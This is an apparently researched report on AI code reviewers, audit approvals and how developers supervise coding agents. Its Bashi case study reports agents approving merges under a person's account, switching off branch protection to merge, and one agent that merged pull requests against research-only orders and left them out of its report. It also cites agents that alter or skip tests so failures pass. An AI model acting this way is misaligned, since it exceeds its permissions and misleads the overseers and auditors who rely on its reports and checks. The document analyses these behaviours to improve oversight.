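GitHub's ReviewBench provides some evidence on how much that helps. It consists of 219 pull requests from public codebases, with a list of known faults used to measure what share a reviewing agent finds. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that GitHub compiled the list from human reviewers' comments, later repairs, analysis tools and AI models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, with a budget of $3 a review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus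 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

Adding a second company's model reduced the share of missed critical bugs from 38.7% to 33.8%, or by about one in eight. The reduction was probably this small because the two models miss many of the same bugs. If two reviewers each missed 38.7% and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 15%. The two models had to share the $3, which may have lowered how many bugs each caught. But if they split it evenly and their mistakes were independent, each must have caught only about 42% of the bugs with its half. This seems low, given that GitHub's cheapest service catches an estimated 57% of issues for about 19 cents, although GitHub measured that figure differently.

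The true share of faults caught is probably lower than these figures. A fault that no person, tool or model has noticed isn't on the list, so missing it doesn't lower a reviewing agent's score.

GitHub's results also show that separate runs of the same model find different bugs, so Monperrus is wrong to call agents' reviews deterministic. The Claude Code team saw an extreme case when agents reviewed and repaired one pull request more than 50 times overnight. About 59% of the places that the reviewing agent kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the agent had missed them then. The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the average number of reviews before a change passed fell from 2.08 to 1.32. That saves time, but the extra rounds had been finding some real bugs, so fewer rounds are an improvement only if the first one now finds more. The team therefore tracks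 the share of bugs caught as well as the number of rounds.

A team can make use of this variation by running several reviewers and combining their findings. GitHub's cheapest tier uses four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. The Claude Code team's agents vote in a similar way. Voting spares engineers a lot of false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer notices. Letting any one reviewer hold up an approval would make better use of different models, but it would also send more changes to people. A team could have the reviewers vote on which comments to post, and still refuse automatic approval whenever any one of them reports something serious.

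ReviewBench measures how much reviewers' mistakes overlap. It doesn't show whether a model overlooks the kinds of fault it tends to write, which Monperrus lists as an open question. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, comes closer to answering it. Imbue had one agent write code for benchmark tasks, a second review it and a third make the changes the reviewer asked for. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average test score did not change significantly. That may be because the third agent broke working code while trying to improve it, or because the tests didn't measure the problems the reviewers found.

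A writing agent and a reviewing agent can share blind spots even if different companies built them, because they usually read the same ticket and codebase. If neither the ticket nor the code mentions that an auditor needs the export log, both agents may think it is fine to remove it. More generally, agents don't know a system's past incidents or the operating limits that exist only outside the codebase, according to @IT's summary of GitHub's May guide. A human colleague may know these things.

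Cost no longer does much to prevent companies from using several reviewers. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised agents check each change and a coordinating agent combines their findings. GitHub's most thorough tier uses eight reviewers and three models, takes about 12 minutes and costs a median of $7.90. At that price, the invoicing company would pay roughly $1,300 a week for its 167 changes. GitHub estimates that this tier catches 67% of the issues, compared with 57% for the cheapest. Its estimate for live use is based partly on how much extra human review the changes still need, so a company that stopped human review entirely would lose one of the best ways to find out what its agents miss.

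### Where the invoicing company could draw the line

The company's best first step is to list what harm a faulty change would do and how soon somebody would notice. A misspelling on a help page does little harm, and a customer will point it out. A one-cent tax error can affect every invoice for months before anyone complains. Changes to the code that calculates tax therefore need approval from one person, and probably two, even if agents make fewer mistakes there than in the help pages.

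If the invoicing company could merge 58% of its changes without review, as Vercel does, its engineers would have 70 left to review each week and about 43 minutes for each, up from half an hour before they started using agents. But Vercel's figure comes from a codebase full of web pages. Much of the invoicing company's code affects money, so perhaps only 30% of its changes would qualify. Reviewers would then have about 26 minutes for each remaining change, compared with 18 if they reviewed every change, but still less than the original half hour.

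The company should also require a person's approval for any change that removes or weakens an existing test, however small, even though Vercel lists tests as low-risk work. Unreviewed merging relies on tests to catch mistakes, and @IT reports GitHub's warning that agents sometimes delete or skip them, or alter the checks so that a failure counts as a pass. An agent that adds a new test does little harm, so that work can stay on the list.

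Features behind a flag need similar care. Both Vercel and the Claude Code team let some of this code in without human approval, which is reasonable while the feature is off and no customer can use it. But other agents may start building on the code in the meantime, and turning the feature on may take only a click in a settings page, with no pull request or reviewer. The company should require someone to review the whole feature before anyone turns it on.

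## Who made the decision when an agent uses a person's account?

A rule that a person must approve changes to tax-related code works only if the team can tell whether a person did. GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not who was using the account. When an engineer lets an agent work through the engineer's account, the agent can approve changes in the engineer's name, whether or not the engineer told it to.

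### Why an auditor relies on approvals

Suppose an engineer at the invoicing company wants to divert payments to himself by changing the bank account number printed on customers' invoices. If he can approve his own changes, nobody else has to know. Separation of duties requires a colleague to approve the change, so he must either deceive her or bring her into the scheme. Review by a colleague also catches honest mistakes, because an author who misunderstood time zones while writing a fix will probably misunderstand them again while checking it.

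Customers can't see whether the company follows this rule, but they can ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023). According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, the 2022 revision stresses separation of duties in software changes, so that no one can approve or test their own work.

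An auditor arrives months after most changes were made and looks at only a few of them. In *Watch a real SOC 2 audit sample request get handled*, Kothari describes how his company's auditor chose three pull requests from more than 160 and asked for a full-page copy of each, showing the changed lines, the reviews and the merge. The company filed the copies as evidence of testing and of separation of duties.

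The auditor can see from such a page that a second account approved the change, and she infers that a second person reviewed it. Reviewers have always approved some changes at a glance, so this was never certain, but she could usually assume that a person had at least clicked the button.

### A startup with three engineers

Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examines all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team.

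SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but it doesn't require two people to look at each change. The company chooses what evidence to offer. Bashi chose a passing required check and an approval from an account other than the author's.

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at the same time. One session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for the others and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The rest mostly wrote code. All of them used Manji's GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection settings. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had an identity of its own.

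He links 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to agents. Only 229 of them carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He inferred that the other 428 were also opened by agents because they came from his account without a marker. He could check 342 of these against saved transcripts, which showed that an agent had opened 330. A search of this codebase for markers would have found only about a third of the pull requests he links to agents.

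Bashi enforced its rule without interruption from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main branch (the shared version of the code), excluding routine updates by a bot, met the rule. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. For the other 71, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted each of those approvals.

As Manji, the technical lead, had intended, an agent reviewed each pull request an engineer opened, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current version and submitted an approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71 cases, the engineer's change also carried an agent's marker. In those cases, one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed the change as the engineer's work, approved by Manji.

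Manji had made some of these decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He had left others to agents with instructions to look for faults. He didn't record which were which, and nobody can reconstruct that now. So the number of changes that went in without a person's decision could be anything from zero to 71.

### How to test a merge

Manji did not rely on the branch protection settings to tell him that the 263 merges had met the rule. He recomputed the result for each merge from GitHub's records, in four steps:

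1. Find the final version of the pull request and the time of the merge.
2. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review. At least one of those left must name the final version.
3. Collect every run of the required check on the final version that started before the merge. If there is none, the merge fails the test.
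4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.

The times and versions matter because someone can edit a change after it has been approved. For example, if the colleague approves the contractor's time-zone fix at 10:00, and he adds a line at 10:05 and merges at 10:10, the merge fails the second step because her approval doesn't cover the extra line. If she approves the new version at 10:06 but the tests run from 10:09 to 10:14, the merge fails the fourth step even if the tests pass, because nobody knew the result when he merged.

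GitHub's interface normally returns only the latest attempt at a check. Manji fetched every attempt, so a successful rerun after the merge couldn't hide an earlier failure. The analysis took around a thousand read-only requests, few enough for a company to repeat it every night.

Branch protection should make every merge into a protected branch pass the test. The test is still useful because it finds merges made while someone had switched protection off, and merges into branches that never had it. But all 71 merges that Manji's agents approved also pass, because the test compares accounts and can't detect whether a person or an agent was using them.

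Tying approvals to exact versions also produces some approvals that mean very little. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the pull request had since changed. In 29 of those cases, the only new material was the latest main branch, which the team had already accepted. One engineer said that approving again took almost no effort when the change itself was the same, but a manager who counts approvals would still count these as reviews.

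### Merges that failed the test

Before 28 September, only 103 of 391 merges passed. The tests had succeeded on 379 of the 391, so most of the merges that didn't pass lacked an approval. Bashi was still building its process then, and administrators could merge without approval.

The later failures are more revealing because the team was supposed to be following the rule by then. Of 59 merges between 28 September and 2 October, 18 failed, and 17 of those went into protected branches. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The next day, during an emergency security repair, a script began turning off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turning it back on afterwards. The team approved 13 of the 17 changes after merging them and never approved the other four.

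An emergency can justify this, and Manji expects an auditor to treat approval after the fact, under a recorded emergency procedure, differently from no approval at all. But GitHub's settings page shows only the current state, so anyone who looked a minute later would have seen the protection in place. Bashi's subscription didn't include access to the organisation's audit log through GitHub's programming interface, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from the company's change log and the agents' transcripts. Agents had issued every settings change he found in the transcripts, but the transcripts couldn't show any changes people made on the website.

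The change log wrongly recorded four merges on 1 October as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. With enforcement off, only the merge script still checked whether the tests had passed, and it read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. The harm was probably small, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch. The team corrected the script to read the required check for the exact version being merged.

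The fastest sequence came on 14 October. Agents had built a redesign of the product's screens as a stack, a chain of pull requests that each build on the one below, so that a reviewer can read a large change in pieces. One engineer approved all eight pull requests within ten minutes, with a written review of each. An agent then ran a single command that merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so when the command merged the lower six of those seven, their approvals were for old versions and the tests hadn't run on the new ones. Those tests started eight to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

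Bashi protected only its main and release branches, so no setting stopped the agent. The team's rule covered the same two branches, so the agent didn't break it either. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, still had to enter the main branch, where the protection worked. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval, the engineer approved the new version 34 minutes after the seven merges, and the tests passed before the final merge.

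Bashi's design is reasonable because faults in a working branch don't reach customers. But it leaves a misleading history, which shows the technical lead merging seven pull requests in under a minute, six of them on outdated approvals. The final approval also doesn't show whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as its parts.

An approval that a person gives deliberately can also be misleading. On 16 October one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones. Both changes were then merged through Manji's account without the fix. He now recommends that reviewers put conditions in a request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval.

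People shared passwords, switched off controls in emergencies and wrote scripts that misread test results long before coding agents existed. Manji argues that agents ran into such weaknesses many times a day, and always under a person's name.

### What the engineers say their approval means

For the 192 merges with an engineer's approval, Manji couldn't check who had submitted the approval because he had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. He instead asked both engineers to rate, out of five, how far they agreed that they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered three and the other answered four.

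The engineer who gave three approvals works with review agents, which read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, reads the exact text that will go out and decides whether to post it. Each approval means that a person has confirmed what the agents found and accepted the change. That person may not have read the code, so the approval offers little protection against faults the agents missed. An auditor would be wrong to treat it as a colleague's line-by-line review, even though a person made the decision.

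Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The other tried boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs the code should accept. Both said review added little when it only repeated what the tests or a model could already show. If they are right, the invoicing company would learn more about a reviewer's work from a note of what she tried than from the time she spent on the page.

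The two respondents were answering their own manager, who could easily guess which of them had written what, so they may have described their reviews as more careful than they are. Still, an engineer who wanted to look diligent would be unlikely to volunteer that agents draft the reviews.

A team could write down what it means by approving a pull request. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) argues that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. An agent may settle a choice that the ticket left open, and the reviewer sees only the resulting code. The paper suggests listing every such choice in the pull request and having a second reviewer look at changes that involve important ones. In the faster invoice export example, the line "stopped recording exports in the audit log" would have given the reviewer something to object to. The recommendation comes from philosophical argument,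 and nobody has tried it with software teams. It also depends on the agent recognising that it made a choice.

### Executing a merge and deciding on it

Researchers who study public code face the same gap. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev dataset by who made the first commit and who did the merge. Agents had started at least 96% of those made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people had started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People's accounts did nearly all the merging in both groups, and automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged.

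Even those 54 merges don't show that a machine made the decision. In 33 of them, a bot carried out the merge after a person had finished a review. The other 21 have no recorded review, but a person may have told GitHub in advance to merge the change once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan distinguish between executing a merge and deciding on it. An agent can safely execute a merge after a person has decided on it, which is how Clinton describes the arrangement at Anthropic.

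Chung and Hassan treat the 21 merges as an upper limit on how often agents acted on their own authority, but the Bashi case shows why that limit is too low to rely on. They count an account as an agent's if GitHub marks it as a bot or if its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "devin". By that test, Manji's account would count as a person's. Excluding automated updates, it carried out 317 of Bashi's 332 merges between 28 September and 16 October, and agents issued the command for at least 262 of them. Their method would have found almost no merges by agents in Bashi.

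The difference between tools may partly have the same cause. Codex works through its user's account, so an agent may have started some of the pull requests that Chung and Hassan count as started by people. Most of their data also come from mid-2025, when fewer teams let agents merge anything.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 78% of the merged agent pull requests in its public sample were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 58% of the human ones. A colleague may have approved the change before it was merged, so this doesn't prove that people accepted their own agents' work unchecked. But a project that wants a second person involved can't assume that one will be, and the study recommends that projects consider requiring third-party approval.

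### The person who asked for the change

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if an engineer asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for a pull request in a codebase that requires approvals, her approval doesn't count towards the required number. She can still record one, but somebody else has to approve the change before it can be merged.

The rule treats the person who asked for the change as its author, so an engineer who writes a ticket can't also count as the second person on her agent's work. GitHub can enforce this because Copilot has an agent identity and GitHub records who gave it the task.

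Other agents may not get the same treatment, so giving them their own identities, the obvious remedy for Bashi's problem, could create a new one. Manji's agents had opened 185 of the 263 merged pull requests through his account. That made him the author on record, so his own approval couldn't count and an engineer's account had to approve each one. If the agents had had their own identities, GitHub would not have treated him as the author. He could have assigned the tasks and met the rule by approving all 185 pull requests himself, without either engineer seeing the code.

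Manji mentions GitHub's rule for Copilot, but his checklist for other teams has no equivalent. The checklist includes a setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to add code, but if an agent added the code, the person who requested it could still approve it. A team that gives its agents identities should therefore also record who requested each change and not count that person's approval, using an automated check if the platform can't enforce this.

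### Remedies and their gaps

Separate accounts for agents are still useful. With them, Bashi could have seen immediately which pull requests, approvals and merges came from agents, without matching commands in about 2,200 transcript files. But on GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so one agent can open a pull request and another can approve it from a different account without any person taking part.

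To prevent that, Manji proposes counting only approvals from named people. Teams would require approval from the files' owners and list only people as owners, as Anthropic's training course also advises. Agents could still comment and review. The safeguard fails if an agent has access to credentials that let it use an owner's account.

It also takes time. At half an hour each, proper reviews of the 71 changes would have taken about 35 hours over two weeks, in a team of three who were also running agents and building a product. A team that can't spare those hours will be tempted to let people approve changes without reading them. The record would then correctly show that a person approved each change, but not whether anyone had read it.

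A company can avoid some of this by openly letting agents approve certain changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of the company's pull requests are merged without a human reviewer, and that Intercom labels and logs each of these approvals. Intercom says it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the process meets SOC 2 and other standards. This is Intercom's own account, but it is consistent with the SOC 2 criteria, which don't require two people. At Bashi, the problem was that an auditor would have mistaken an agent's approval for the technical lead's.

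Manji would also let only people change the protection settings. An agent with an administrator's account can suspend the rule meant to restrain it, as Bashi's did. Written instructions are a weak substitute for removing that power. On 19 August, an agent with orders to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. It left the merges out of its report, and the team discovered them through a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents over the following weeks, three were fully enforced by a technical control and 35 were text alone. *(No) Separation of Concerns* explains that a sentence in an instruction file records what a team intends but doesn't enforce it.

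People can also switch off protection, and in an emergency they sometimes should. The team therefore needs a lasting record of each change to the settings, including who made it, when and why. If agents can edit that record, it has the same weakness as Bashi's change log, which agents helped write and which listed four failing merges as passing.

The same applies to a record of decisions. Suppose an agent adds a note to every approval saying that the technical lead agreed to it. The note could be true, but the agent would be the only source for it. Manji argues that a decision record counts as independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. The simplest example is the person's own approval, given from an account that no agent can use.

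Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at the software company JFrog, propose a more elaborate record in *Agentic process evidence*. Their system would log each agent session's prompts, commands and replies, and store the logs where the agent can't reach them. When somebody commits the code, the system would sign a statement that links that exact version to the sessions behind it and names the models, the tools, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. A gate before release would block any change whose statement was missing or didn't match. An auditor could then trace a line of code back to the instructions that produced it.

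That would have filled several of the gaps in Manji's history, but he still wouldn't have known who made the decision. A signature shows that nobody has altered the statement since the system signed it. As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it doesn't show that the statement is true or complete. If an agent had used a reviewer's account and the system copied the reviewer's name from GitHub, the signed statement would also name the wrong decision-maker, and the signature would make the error look more reliable. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and don't report using it.

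Of the eight remedies on Manji's checklist in Bashi, only the requirement that merge tools read the right test result was in place during the study. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using his account. He plans to give them their own identity, restrict which approvals count and decide which branches the rule covers before the auditor arrives.

### What an auditor would make of it

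Manji expects the auditor to test the changes that reached customers. An agent had submitted the only valid approval for 71 of the 263 merges, and 43 of those 71 had reached customers by 16 October. If the auditor picked three of the 263 merges at random, there would be about a 61% chance of getting at least one of the 71. Manji thinks the auditor would assume he had given that approval himself. He intends to disclose the practice in the system description Bashi gives the auditor. He suggests that companies in the same position keep a record showing that a person with authority owned each decision.

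No auditor has yet assessed any of this. The evidence comes from one startup with one codebase, and enforcement ran uninterrupted for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. He has reason to make his company look candid to its clients, but he might equally have left out the least flattering incidents. The 27% figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere. A company that lets agents use its engineers' accounts can't find its own figure on GitHub, and it may have little time to look for it in Claude Code's transcripts, which the tool deletes after about 30 days.

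KPMG says forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria are expected to cover AI. Unless they arrive first, Bashi's auditor will have to decide whether an approval that an agent submitted under the technical lead's name counts as evidence that a second person approved the change.

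## How do people supervise an agent while it works?

An agent's pull request shows the code but not everything the agent did to produce it. The agent may have run commands, opened files that contain passwords or deleted rows from a database. Anyone who wants to influence those actions has to supervise the agent while it works. How much influence they have depends on the product's design and on how closely they pay attention.

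### One migration, five roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To see how these roles differ, suppose the invoicing company decides to store its due dates with a time zone. This requires a database migration, which changes the structure of stored data and converts the existing records. The company has two million invoices to convert, and its reminder emails depend on the old format.

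If the engineer is the operator, she plans the migration and runs it herself. The agent suggests the next line of the conversion script or summarises the database's manual when she asks. She sees every step because she carries it out, and she decides which time zone to assume for old invoices.

A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She might leave the conversion script to the agent and repair the reminder emails herself, because she knows them better. She can follow its progress, change its work directly and take over at any time, for example if it keeps rerunning a script that fails.

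A person who supervises as a consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for her advice as it goes. For example, it might ask which time zone applies to a customer with offices in São Paulo and Lisbon. She can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but she may not be able to edit its script or take over.

An approver gets a message only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires permission. The agent makes other choices itself, such as which time zone rule to use. The approver can read the agent's plan, but it doesn't ask for her opinion. Her main decision is whether the agent may run its script on the live database.

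A person who supervises an agent's invoice migration as an observer can read a log of the work, but her only control is an emergency switch that stops the agent. If she uses it halfway through, a million invoices may be in the new format and a million in the old one.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, so the same agent could work in any of these ways. To find out how much human help an agent needs, they suggest running a task with none, then adding a little more each round until the result is good enough. The invoicing company could do this on a copy of its database. If the agent gets the dates right only after somebody explains the customer with two offices, it needs a consultant.

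But the engineer can't always choose her role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied these levels to 30 products and found five in which users cannot easily intervene once the agent has started. In six business products, an event such as a new email can start the agent, and nobody takes part while it runs.

An agent can also have more autonomy in practice than company policy gives it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains that this happens when people grant approvals as a formality. An engineer who clicks "yes" every time is acting more as an observer than an approver.

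### How much freedom developers give

Most developers say they want to keep the final decision. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and their labels closely matched those of two researchers who recoded a sample by hand. The median answer let AI produce the work but required the developer's approval before it took effect. About 74% of answers allowed AI no more autonomy than that. Another 10% would let AI proceed unless the developer vetoed it, and 16% accepted full automation.

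Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, but accountability had no clear effect on whether they would waive the required approval. They were more willing to waive it when a task was mentally demanding, and less willing when they identified with the task. An engineer working on a demanding migration may therefore be tempted to hand over decisions that are also hard to check.

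These are preferences, and they come from people at a company that promotes AI heavily. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) instead asked developers how they work with the agents they already use. They recruited participants in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. To reach developers outside North America, they then used Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6.

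The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the respondents finished suspiciously fast, which may have removed some honest answers as well as careless or automated ones. Nearly two thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample isn't representative of developers and leaves out people who have given up on agents, and the data are self-reported.

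Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from one (close supervision) to five (independent work). Just over half gave a four or five for testing, compared with 34% for planning. But autonomy depended much more on who was supervising the agent than on which of these activities it was doing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

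Developers may still consider the task. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular activities. One may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while a colleague does the opposite. The activities are also broad. Testing, for example, can involve a practice database or the live one.

Similarly, Choudhuri and colleagues found that the factors they measured, including the type of task, explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Accounting for each developer's general inclination to accept autonomy raised this to 49%.

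At the invoicing company, one engineer might read every command in the migration, while another might leave the agent to run unattended. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely and which need approval, so that the safety of customers' invoices doesn't depend on which engineer is supervising.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Even so, 61% of this group (64 of 105) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

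The 61% includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, which makes it less alarming. A developer who approves every web request without looking but studies each database command would count. Among all respondents, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also reasonable, but 21% is still a lot for files this sensitive.

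Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change removes and adds, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission request for the migration might show a one-line command that starts the script, and the engineer would have to work out what the script will do to two million invoices.

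Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, but companies shouldn't expect much from training that only describes past incidents.

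### Why frequent requests weaken attention

Suppose an agent asks the engineer for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. If she spends 20 seconds on each, reviewing them takes more than an hour a day, and she finds a dangerous one about once every two weeks. Almost every request she reads carefully is safe, so she learns to stop reading them. The requests also interrupt her other work. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people became less attentive to warnings as they saw more of them, and monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks.

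Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. The high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with fatigue, though some of it may reflect the kind of tester who gets through 50 requests.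 The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so engineers may do better with their own company's database.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the total only to 943.

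Anthropic sells this product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. A classifier could also score well by blocking too much. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, so the engineer should decide when the migration runs on the real invoices.

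With fewer requests, she might read that one properly, but she might also be out of practice. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the less often a system fails, the less practised people become at catching its remaining failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends checking whether reviewers notice test proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless, and blocking those actions before they take effect. It also suggests tracking how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they refuse them.

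People seem more attentive when they have a real choice to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users can reject a plan that is unsatisfactory but not dangerous. But in a plan for the migration, the agent would state which time zone it will assume, and the engineer probably has an opinion about that. She could approve the plan and then the live run, with few requests in between.

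### Watching, waiting and stepping in

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions but interrupt it more often. Anthropic found this in Claude Code usage data in February 2026, before it released auto mode to the public. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

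These users may be actively monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. But interruptions would probably rise even if they paid no closer attention, because someone who has turned off permission requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one. People who find agents frustrating are also less likely to reach their 750th session.

People mostly correct an agent between turns. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, mostly by sending a correction once the agent had finished. This works well when turns are short, as most were in the study. But if an agent converts invoices overnight using the wrong time zone, nobody corrects it until morning.

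In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent with new instructions, fixing things by hand, and updating the files that guide later work. Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots did not include waiting as a separate stage. The developers used this time to start other agents, do other work or, in one case, "just watch YouTube".

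Waiting is safer if the plan is good. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, in which developers described putting more effort into planning so that they could leave the agent alone for longer. One wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could change, the behaviour it should produce and what it must not touch. For the migration, the list of things not to touch should include the audit log. Others had one agent watch for another getting stuck, or set up hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at fixed points, for example to run a test after every edit.

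The study doesn't show which of these practices work. Its sessions were short, the participants had seen Sheridan's stages before they drew their own, and people who describe their methods on Reddit are probably unusually enthusiastic about them.

Supervising agents is also demanding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the most demanding, with 58% rating it that way. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show which causes which.

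Better tools can help an engineer keep track of several agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested one such tool with 16 participants, who completed more tickets, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But some felt less familiar with the code, and participants didn't always know how to steer an agent that needed their input. If an agent running a migration stops to ask a question after the engineer has spent three hours on another ticket, she may reply in ten seconds but need 20 minutes to understand the question properly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore recommends measuring both how long a person takes to respond and how long they take to be competently in control.

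### What developers want before they grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 66% wanted more reliable work. About 35% wanted agents to show what they were doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what agents could do, and 19% wanted to be able to undo mistakes or contain the damage. Altogether, 59% mentioned at least one of those last three, so better models alone probably wouldn't satisfy them.

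For the migration, the agent could list the tables it will change and convert a sample of 100 invoices before converting the rest. It could work on a copy of the database until the engineer is satisfied. The company could also keep the old due dates alongside the new ones for a month, in case the reminder emails go wrong. Few respondents mentioned being able to undo mistakes, but it may be the most valuable protection for this task because it still works when everyone has misunderstood something.

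Developers most often step in to correct misunderstandings. In the same survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Permission requests are poorly suited to catching misunderstandings, since each command in a migration with the wrong time zone can look normal. The developer would catch the mistake if the agent asked about the time zone. Most respondents (57%) wanted agents to stop when instructions were ambiguous. In the *SWE-chat* data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

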